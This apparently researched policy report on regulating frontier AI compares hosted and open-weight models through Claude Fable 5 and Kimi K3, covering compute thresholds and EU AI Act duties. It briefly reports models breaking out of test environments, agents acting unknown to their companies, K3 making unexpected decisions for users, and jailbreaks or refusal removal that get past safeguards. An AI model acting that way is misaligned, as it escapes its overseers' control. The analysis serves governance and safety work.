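# Regulating frontier AI models: what current rules can control in hosted and open-weight development

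## Hosted models, published weights and the points where a rule can act

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Laws in the European Union, some US states and China now place duties on companies that build or offer such models. Each law has its own definition of the models it covers, often based on the amount of computing used to train them. How far an authority can enforce those duties depends largely on who holds the model's weights.

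Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour and as the product of a very resource-intensive process. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has the working model. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers or those of its cloud partners and lets customers send requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter.

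Two models from the summer of 2026 serve as examples throughout. Claude Fable 5 is a hosted model that the American developer Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, with filters that pass requests on certain subjects to a weaker model. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026) still listed it as generally available, alongside its successors Fable 5.1 and 5.2, through Anthropic's services and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Kimi K3 is a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, which first offered it as a hosted service. The company promised in *Kimi K3* (2026) to release the full weights by 27 July, and Chang reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026) that it met that deadline. Developers can now download the model, fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) and deploy it.

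### What a developer can do with a hosted model

Every request to a hosted model passes through machines that the developer or a cloud partner runs, so the developer can log use, refuse requests or customers, patch the service and withdraw it. Fable 5 provides an example of each, although most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic itself.

Anthropic keeps the prompts and answers of Fable 5 for at least 30 days by default, including those that arrive through other companies' clouds. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt in the hope that one works, and an espionage campaign may look harmless message by message. Data from customers of Amazon's and Google's clouds stays in those clouds, however, and Anthropic's *Developing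 Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a plan under which some businesses will hold the monitoring data in storage they control. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no retention. An authority that wants the records of a suspected misuse may therefore have to ask Anthropic, a cloud company or the customer, and for some traffic the records will not exist.

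Anthropic runs classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request for misuse and can stop Fable 5 from answering. When a classifier flags a request on cybersecurity, on biology and chemistry, or on distillation (training another model on Fable 5's outputs), the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. The share can be far higher in technical work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that Fable 5 fell back to the older model on 35 per cent of the tasks in one software-engineering benchmark, in tests that Moonshot ran for its own launch.

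The filters are imperfect. External testers in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats the safeguards across the board) in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic considers complete prevention probably impossible and aims to make any remaining method slow and costly enough to catch before people use it at scale. That strategy relies on the logs as much as on the filters, so looser retention rules reduce safety even while the filters stay on.

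Anthropic can also choose its customers. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted. Only approved partners, at first a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, may use it.

Developers can patch hosted models quickly. Two days after launch, Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, because it had changed a safeguard on the development of frontier language models. Anthropic states that the new version of the safeguard passes the request to an Opus model. With a later release, it also relaxed its cybersecurity restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, customers may use that model to discover software vulnerabilities but still not to develop exploits for them. Developers can also withdraw hosted models, and Anthropic has already suspended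 access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 once, then later restored it.

### What changes when the weights are public

None of this applies to a copy of the weights on someone else's machine. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models "come with no undo button" because anyone can copy and share the files indefinitely, and a holder can bypass the built-in safeguards or train them away. Publishing a new version does not replace the old one either. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights of a successor to K3 in November. Every existing copy of K3 stayed as it was.

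Moonshot still controls its own service. It sells K3 through its website, its apps and an API (which lets other companies' software send requests to the model), and there it can log and refuse requests and patch or withdraw the model, much as Anthropic can. But customers it turns away can go elsewhere. On the day the weights came out, the programmer Simon Willison counted seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price (Willison (2026), *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Open-weight models are therefore usually hosted too, but they differ from hosted-only models in that no single host can shut them off.

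K3's size reduces the number of likely hosts. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, but Moonshot AI recommends running the model on systems with 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. That recommendation is for efficiency and is not a minimum, but most people will probably still use K3 through a company with a data centre, which is easier to find than an individual who has downloaded the weights.

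There is also a short period, before the weights are published, when an open-weight model is only hosted. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), and published the weights eleven days later. It put K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October and published the weights in early November. During those periods, outsiders could already test the models, and Moonshot could still have changed them or cancelled publication.

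### Open-weight and open-source

The Beijing announcement calls K3 "open-source", but Moonshot's model card calls it "open-weight". The difference matters wherever a law places lighter requirements on open-source models.

In science, open source traditionally means that code, data and methods are all public. In software, it also means a standard licence that lets others modify and redistribute the work. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, has issued a definition for AI that meets both standards, according to Özcan and colleagues. Many "open" AI releases fall short because the developer withholds the training data or part of the code. Outsiders can run and alter such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or inspect what went into it.

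K3's licence alone keeps it from being open source. Any company that runs models as a service and whose group revenue exceeds 20 million US dollars over twelve consecutive months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Willison, who quotes the clause, gives Moonshot credit for never calling the licence open source. The clause looks like a way to earn money from large hosts rather than a safety measure, but it also requires K3's biggest commercial hosts to be in contact with its developer, which a regulator might value.

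However, a licence is a weak substitute for technical control. Meta's licence for its open-weight models forbade military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway. They conclude that who can get the weights is a more pressing question for governance than what the licence allows. That seems right for misuse by people willing to ignore a contract, but less obviously right for large companies, which usually read the licence and have assets to lose.

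### The enforcement points

An enforcement point is a stage in a model's life cycle at which an authority can identify someone and make them do something or stop. There are eight, from the chips used to train the model to the person who types in a request. The table lists who is present at each, whether or not any law yet binds them.

| Enforcement point | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
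| Chips | Chip makers and sellers; companies that rent out computing | The same |
| Training | The developer; the company that rents it computing | The same |
| Internal use | The developer and its staff | The same, until publication |
| Testing | The developer and the outside testers it admits | The same before publication; afterwards also anyone with the weights and the hardware |
| Release | The developer; its cloud partners | The developer; the site that stores the weights for download |
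| Hosting | The developer; its cloud partners | The developer, for its own service; every other company that runs the model for customers |
| Modification | The developer; customers, as far as its service lets them | Anyone with the weights |
| Use | Account holders with the developer or a cloud partner | Account holders with any host; people who run their own copy |

The two columns are nearly the same up to release, since an open-weight model starts out secret like any other. A frontier model can do consequential work inside the company before any customer has seen it, and at that stage only the developer can be held responsible for it. Moonshot AI says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design.

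The two columns differ from release onwards. Anthropic runs Fable 5 as a service, so keeping it available is a continuing decision that the company can reverse. Moonshot's decision to publish K3 was final, and from then on the people who matter are hosts, modifiers (those who alter another developer's model, usually by fine-tuning) and users. Some of them are well-known companies, but others may be unknown to Moonshot and to every government.

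A European or American authority may also know exactly who published K3 but have little power over the company, Moonshot, because it is in Beijing. The authority may have more power over a host or download site in its own territory.

### Rules on capabilities and rules on uses

A rule can target what a model is able to do or what somebody does with it. A capability rule puts duties on the developer because the model could, for example, help an attacker break into a power company's network, even if no one has tried. It might require the developer to test for that ability before release. A use rule applies to the person who acts. It forbids the break-in itself, or sets conditions on a business that uses AI for a sensitive task. The criminal law on hacking is a use rule, and it applies whether the hacker used Fable 5, K3 or no AI at all.

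Current rules on frontier models address a small number of capabilities, including cyberattack and help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic says that its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, excel at finding and exploiting software flaws and can carry out several stages of an intrusion in sequence. To illustrate the biological risk, it describes a test in which models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Its models, with no explicit training for the task, did better than specialised protein models. This virus is used to carry gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

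Another danger is loss of control, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it in ways they cannot readily detect or stop. Developers test for early signs of this. In an automated assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic looked for behaviour such as deception and found a low level, similar to that of Opus 4.8. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets minor problems or unclear instructions. This falls far short of loss of control, but it also concerns whether a system stays within the limits people set for it. Rules on use are poorly suited to this danger because there may be no user who meant any harm.

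The case for capability rules rests on timing. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had yet occurred, but argued that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake because no one can recall a model after its release. But the dangerous capabilities are also useful. A security team looking for holes in its own network sends much the same requests as an attacker, so a rule that suppresses the ability takes it from both. Rules on use spare the security team, but they take effect late and require someone to find the culprit.

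A developer that hosts its model can partly avoid this choice. Anthropic left the hacking skill in the weights, blocked most uses of it in Fable 5 and allowed them for vetted defenders in Mythos 5. Moonshot had no such option for the published copies of K3.1 Pro, so it reduced the capability itself. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the company removed cybersecurity data from the training material. By the company's figures, the published model solves 81 per cent of the problems in a hard cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version. This modest reduction also affects defenders who download the model.

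## Working out whether a model is covered

A lawyer or official has to establish whether a law covers a model such as Fable 5 or Kimi K3 before asking what the law requires. Legislators have used four kinds of test: the amount of computing used in training, the size of the developer, the model's assessed capabilities, and whether the developer released it openly. Most laws combine at least two. A model can be covered in one country but not in another, and outsiders often lack the figures to work out whether it is covered.

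### The four kinds of test

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. So does the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July and Congress has not passed. To count as general-purpose in the EU, a model must have been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and be able to generate language, or images or video from text, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

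The main advantage of a compute test is that developers can apply it themselves. They know roughly how much computing they will use before training starts, and nobody has to agree on which abilities are dangerous. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, called the 10^23 threshold a fairly straightforward criterion that companies should find easy to assess. A compute test can also take effect early, as in the FRONTIER Act, which would cover a company that has only "initiated the training" of a large enough model.

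California and New York place their heavier duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. Utah's HB 286, which failed in the state Senate this year, used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act would measure both revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company below both tiers would still have basic duties if it trained a model above the compute line. Representative Scott Franklin, a supporter quoted in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, argues that tying coverage to large research budgets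 leaves smaller innovators free to build. His argument is fair, but few small companies could afford 10^26 operations anyway, so the size tests matter mostly for well-funded newcomers.

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses a capability test, which measures what a model can do, and contains no compute figure. It directs several agencies to develop a classified process for assessing cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered. Coverage leads only to a voluntary review before release, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

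This kind of test comes closest to the actual concern, since a government worried about cyberattacks would measure a model's skill at them. But because the threshold is secret, a developer cannot work out for itself whether its model is covered. It can ask the government, but it cannot check the answer. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the process to operate as a classified intelligence function, without the definitions that public rulemaking would produce.

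The EU also has a capability test. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as benchmark results, the size of the training data and the number of business users. A provider whose model is above that threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk.

The EU lifts some duties from open-source models, but none from those with systemic risk, while the American review appears to leave out open models altogether. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* cites unnamed sources who say the unpublished framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. By their account, Fable 5 is an obvious candidate because of its hacking skills, while K3 is excluded, however well it performs, because it isn't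 closed-source.

The table compares the thresholds as of December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Compute | Company size | Capability or openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Above 10^25 FLOP: presumption of systemic risk | None | Commission can designate models below the line; open-source models lose their exemption at systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | In force | Above 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | None |
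| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by the legislature in 2026 | Appears to match California's | Appears to match California's | None known |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | In force | At least 10^26 | None | Further criteria on technical level and risk |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill | Above 10^26 | $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending; $5 billion and $10 billion for the top tier | None |
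| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | None | None | Classified test of cyber capability; open models reportedly excluded |

The Illinois entries are inferred from the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which groups the Illinois law with California's and New York's as closely related statutes. The Illinois figures are therefore probably the same or similar, but a developer should check the statute itself. The FRONTIER Act's figures come from the July text. Trahan has since outlined a revised version, but its full text was still unreleased at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

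### Estimating training compute

A developer can count its operations from its own records. Everyone else has to estimate, and the usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, that the model learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives the 6.

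The formula uses only active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. Many large models, including K3, are divided into "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. According to Moonshot AI, K3 selects 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active. Using the total would overestimate the compute by a factor of about 27.

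**Hypothetical example.** A developer trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This total is below every frontier threshold in the table, but it is 90 times the EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, so the model still counts as general-purpose and its provider has the EU's basic duties. If the developer trained the same model on 60 trillion tokens instead, the total would double to 1.8 × 10^25 and the EU would presume systemic risk. The American and South Korean thresholds would still be more than five times higher.

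The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on K3's predecessor, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Under the formula, that comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

Moonshot has published only one of the two inputs for K3. The model card gives the number of active parameters but not the number of training tokens, and Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, which covers the technical report in some detail, doesn't give the token count either. Outsiders therefore can't calculate K3's compute properly, but they can calculate how many tokens would take it past a given threshold. Each training token takes about 6.24 × 10^11 operations, so K3 would pass 10^25 FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 at about 160 trillion.

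Sixteen trillion tokens is barely more than the 15.5 trillion used for K2. If Moonshot had used the same amount of text for K3, the estimate would be 9.7 × 10^24, just under the EU line, before counting later training. That later training was extensive, and the Act's recitals count all computing meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. K3 is therefore probably above the EU line. It is probably below the American one, because reaching that would take about 160 trillion tokens, ten times what K2 used. Neither conclusion is certain enough to rely on in an enforcement case.

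The estimate has a margin of error even with both inputs. The formula leaves out some of the computation used to relate distant parts of a long text, and K3 can handle texts of up to a million tokens. The omission is probably modest, because Neurohive reports that very long texts made up only a small share of Moonshot's training. But even a small correction could change which side of the threshold a model this close to it falls on.

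Hosted models can be harder still to assess, because outsiders cannot even count the parameters unless the developer chooses to publish the number.

### The EU exemption for open-source models

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give information to companies that build the models into their products. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both requirements, and those outside the EU do not need to appoint a representative there. Open-source providers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

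To qualify, the provider must make the weights public, along with information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission excludes licences with commercial restrictions and dual licences that make commercial users pay. It also treats collecting users' personal data in exchange for access as making money from the model, unless the data serves security purposes only.

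K3 would almost certainly not qualify for the exemption because of its licence's terms for large hosts. A company checking whether the exemption applies to a model should read the licence before estimating the compute.

A model with systemic risk does not qualify for the exemption, even if its licence meets every requirement. In the hypothetical example, the version trained on 30 trillion tokens could be exempt but the version trained on 60 trillion could not, even if the developer published both on identical terms.

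The exemption reasonably lifts only duties about information, since a developer that publishes its weights and describes its model has already made public much of what the paperwork would contain. Publishing a model does not assess or reduce its systemic risk, so the duties to do so still apply. Publication may even increase the risk. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that the Act treats a model's release strategy and the possibility of removing its safeguards as factors that can influence systemic risk.

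Outsiders inspect an open-weight model after publication, when the developer can no longer recall the weights. This weakens the objection that the stricter regime falls hardest on developers who allow such inspection.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Most companies that work with general-purpose models adapt somebody else's. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, such a company becomes a provider itself if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission assumes that it does if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

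In the hypothetical example, the larger model took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold for modifiers is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A company would have to train the whole model on another 20 trillion tokens to reach it. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens of the company's own documents takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, one twenty-thousandth of the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances.

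The compute used to train the original model is often secret, a difficulty the guidelines acknowledge, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Under the fallback described in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a modifier who does not know the figure and cannot estimate it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not.

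Oddly, a modifier of K3 reaches the fallback line after training on about 5.3 trillion tokens if K3 has systemic risk, but after only about 53 billion if it does not. A large company could reach the lower figure by adapting the model to a new language or industry. A modifier therefore needs to know K3's status before it can work out its own. The first place to check is the list of models with systemic risk, which the Act requires the Commission to publish.

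A modifier that crosses the one-third threshold needs to cover only what it added in its documentation, copyright policy and data summary. For a model with systemic risk, however, it must meet all the systemic-risk duties and notify the Commission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The original developer cannot use the one-third test to argue that an update is too small to count. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the test applies only to downstream companies and that later versions by the same developer remain part of the same model's life cycle.

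The one-third figure appears to be unchanged. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that existing obligations for general-purpose models still apply. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the scope guidelines to 18 July 2026. This looks like a mistake for 2025, because other law firms were already describing the guidelines that year, but a company close to the threshold should check the Commission's site for a newer version.

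The test measures how much computing a modification uses, which can be a poor guide to how much it changes the risk. Someone who trains away a model's refusals may need very little computing, yet may change the risk more than a company that trains the model on a trillion more tokens of Finnish text. The Commission could still treat removing refusals as a significant change, because the one-third figure is only an indication, but someone who does it in secret is unlikely to ask whether it counts.

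American texts take another approach. The FRONTIER Act adds the computing used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning. Read literally, the Act treats even a small adaptation of a model already above 10^26 as another model above 10^26. Its definitions do not make clear whether the person who made the adaptation has "trained" a frontier model and so become a frontier developer.

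### Where the tests go wrong

Training is becoming more efficient, so a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Moonshot claims that K3's design and training methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. Neurohive takes this to mean that K3 reaches the same error on held-out text with about 40% as many operations. If so, a developer using the newer methods could match an older model trained with 10^25 FLOP using only 4 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold. After two such improvements, a developer could match an older 10^26 FLOP model with about 1.6 × 10^25, far below the American thresholds. Moonshot measured the gain itself, and a lower error in predicting text is not the same as greater skill at hacking or biology, but the direction of the trend is hard to dispute.

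Regulators would need to lower a threshold to keep up with this. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the responsible official could only raise the thresholds, even though the official must consider efficiency gains under the same provision. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier federal bill with a 10^26 threshold that the Secretary of Energy could propose to redefine, subject to approval by Congress.

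Developers can get around the compute test through distillation, which trains a model on the output of another, usually larger, model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, many of them generated by a much larger model. The formula gives 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, below every frontier threshold, even if training the larger model took more than 10^26. The smaller model will not acquire all of the larger model's abilities, but it may acquire the ones a regulator cares about. The AI Act's recitals would count the compute used to generate the synthetic text, but they do not clearly count the compute used to train the larger model, which makes up most of the total.

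A company can also distil its own models. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, describes how Moonshot trained nine specialised versions of K3 and then distilled them into the final model. The EU's count should probably include the training of all nine, since Moonshot trained them to improve the final model. Under the narrower wording of the FRONTIER Act, a developer could argue that some of that training belonged to other models.

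Developers can also spend compute when people use the model. A model that works on a problem for longer often does better, but the training total does not include this compute. K3 has settings for low, high and maximum effort, all running on the same weights. genaiassembling reports that open developers have recently progressed faster through longer thinking and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) than by building larger models. The law counts reinforcement learning as training but not longer thinking, so a model could become more dangerous because a customer buys more compute, with no change in its legal status.

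Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a developer's models are. A new laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. In California it would be a frontier developer but would avoid the heavier duties. The FRONTIER Act has a spending test, but it requires developers to meet a revenue test as well, so a company that had spent $3 billion and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June, would make this problem worse. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft adds a revenue threshold to the basic definition of a frontier developer, which could exclude such a laboratory entirely.

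Working out whether a model is covered depends on figures that its developer may not disclose. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* listed even K3's active parameter count as undisclosed at launch, so outsiders could not have made the rough estimate above while Moonshot could still have cancelled publication. A regulator can demand the figures from a company within its reach, but it may have to rely on what a company in Beijing chooses to publish.

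### Why keep compute as a first filter

These faults are serious, but most are reasons not to use compute as the only test. Someone still has to decide which of the many available models deserve close examination, and the other tests are poor ways to make that choice.

The results of capability tests depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In Moonshot's evaluation, K3 wrote working exploits for 14 of 36 software targets. In a joint assessment by the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, according to Neurohive. These results do not contradict each other, because the tasks were different, but whether a legal threshold covered K3 could have depended on which set of tasks it used. Moonshot also left Anthropic's and OpenAI's models out of its comparison because they refused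 the tasks. An official who wants to measure what such a model can do needs the developer to switch off its safeguards first. Capability tests also require a model that already exists, while a compute test can apply from the first day of training.

Missing a dangerous model is a worse error for a compute threshold than including a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model has to do some paperwork and perhaps an assessment, but a dangerous model that is missed may not be examined until after release, which is too late if its weights are open. This favours a fairly low threshold with an easy way for developers of harmless models to get an exemption, and the EU's rules are closer to that than the American ones. The Commission can also designate a distilled or unusually efficient model that falls below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act includes no comparable power, so it relies entirely on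 its 10^26 figure being set correctly.

Legislators also have to decide what the threshold is for. If the aim is to monitor the most capable current models, the threshold should rise as developers build bigger ones, or it will eventually cover ordinary products. If the aim is to cover any model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as training gets cheaper, because such a model remains just as dangerous when better ones appear. The FRONTIER Act says it aims to cover models and developers that present catastrophic risk, which matches the second aim, but it gives its regulator only the power to pursue the first.

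## Holding developers to duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places duties on a model's provider, which is Anthropic for Fable 5 and Moonshot for K3. Every provider must document its model and have a copyright policy. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These extra duties almost certainly apply to Anthropic for Fable 5 and probably to Moonshot for K3, although the published figures are not enough to confirm either.

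### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Act states the duties briefly, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how to meet them. The Commission released the Code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only providers of models with systemic risk need the safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how to assess risks, reduce them and report incidents.

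The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta has not signed. The Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. A company that publishes its models' weights can still sign the code, as Mistral has done.

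A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does. Under the Act's *Article 55*, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, notes that the codes have limited legal effect and that signing one creates no presumption of compliance. The main benefit of signing is that the company and the Commission start from an agreed list of measures. Without signing, Moonshot would have to persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

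### Notification and documentation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their training compute in advance, so the notice should arrive well before release. The provider can include an argument that the model poses no systemic risk, according to EY (2025), and the Commission can designate a model that nobody reported. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to such a model, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains.

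Notifying the Commission late does more harm when a model is open-weight. If the Commission first heard of K3 at launch, it had eleven days to examine the model and raise concerns before copies spread. It is unclear whether Moonshot notified the Commission earlier, or at all.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider to keep a technical file on training, testing and evaluation results and give it to the authorities on request. The provider must also tell companies that build products on the model what the model can and cannot do. Both duties apply to Moonshot, since K3 almost certainly falls outside the open-source exemption.

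These duties are no harder for open-weight developers to meet. Moonshot doesn't know everyone who downloads K3, but it can publish the information for product builders next to the weights.

### Evaluation and risk reduction

Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate its model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave or help with something dangerous. According to Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on technology and security, the Code's risk process applies before a company releases a new model in the EU or significantly updates an existing one.

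The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators, unless they can show that their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or that they could not find a qualified evaluator. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has described outside testing as an obligation under the Act itself. However, Article 55 does not specify who must run the tests, so a company that has not signed the Code could argue that its own staff can run them. The Commission would probably disagree, and no court has yet decided the question.

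The provider must then reduce the risks it finds. Under the Code, safeguards must withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and the provider must consider how it releases the model. Anthropic can rely partly on its classifiers, but Moonshot has no equivalent for downloaded copies of K3, so most of its options come before it publishes the weights. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. It can also offer the model only through its own service at first, or keep the weights private.

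The Code does not prohibit publishing weights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a signatory has to decide before a release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and take corrective action if it isn't. A developer that hosts its model can revisit that decision later and tighten the filters, but one that publishes weights has to allow for everything that modifiers might do with them in the following years. The same model could therefore be acceptable as a hosted service but not as a download, so a serious assessment should consider the two separately.

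### Securing the weights

The provider of a model with systemic risk must protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and tampering. Under the Code, this duty lasts until the provider publishes the weights or deletes them. Moonshot therefore had to protect K3 during the eleven days before publication, or show that it had an equivalent approach, but there was little left to protect afterwards.

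Publishing a model's weights can also affect other developers. The Code exempts a model from its security measures if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can already download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. More hosted models could qualify as open-weight models improve, although the comparison is difficult when each model is better at different tasks.

### Monitoring and incident reports after release

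The duties that providers have after release are the hardest to apply to open weights. Anthropic can search its logs for misuse of Fable 5, although it does not retain everything. Moonshot can do this only for customers of its own service.

Some of the monitoring methods the Code suggests do not depend on logs. A provider can collect reports from users, pay people who find flaws, and watch software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people are using the model. Moonshot could do all of this for K3. It might find a version with the refusals removed if somebody posted it publicly, but it would not see a criminal group running a private copy.

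Incident reporting has a similar weakness. The Code sets deadlines for a first report:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The deadlines start when the provider learns that its model was involved. If someone attacks a hospital with a private copy of K3, Moonshot may never learn that its model was used. Investigators would first have to identify the model and then tell the company. Even then, Moonshot could report the incident but not change the copy used in the attack.

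Reports on hosted models are incomplete too. OpenAI and Anthropic reported to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, after their models broke out of test environments this year. But Virkkunen said in November that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

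When EU legislators banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, they considered that providers can lose control of systems they release. According to the Omnibus, a provider need only take reasonable measures to correct misuse, taking into account how it released the system, including as open source. It mentions tracking and reporting misuse as measures that providers with "effective control" could take. Although this passage concerns finished AI systems, and the duties on general-purpose models are separate, it suggests that the Commission would not demand measures that Moonshot could no longer take after publication. The strongest legal case against an open-weight provider would therefore usually be that it tested too little, or released the weights despite risks it should have found.

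### Older models and the 2026 amendments

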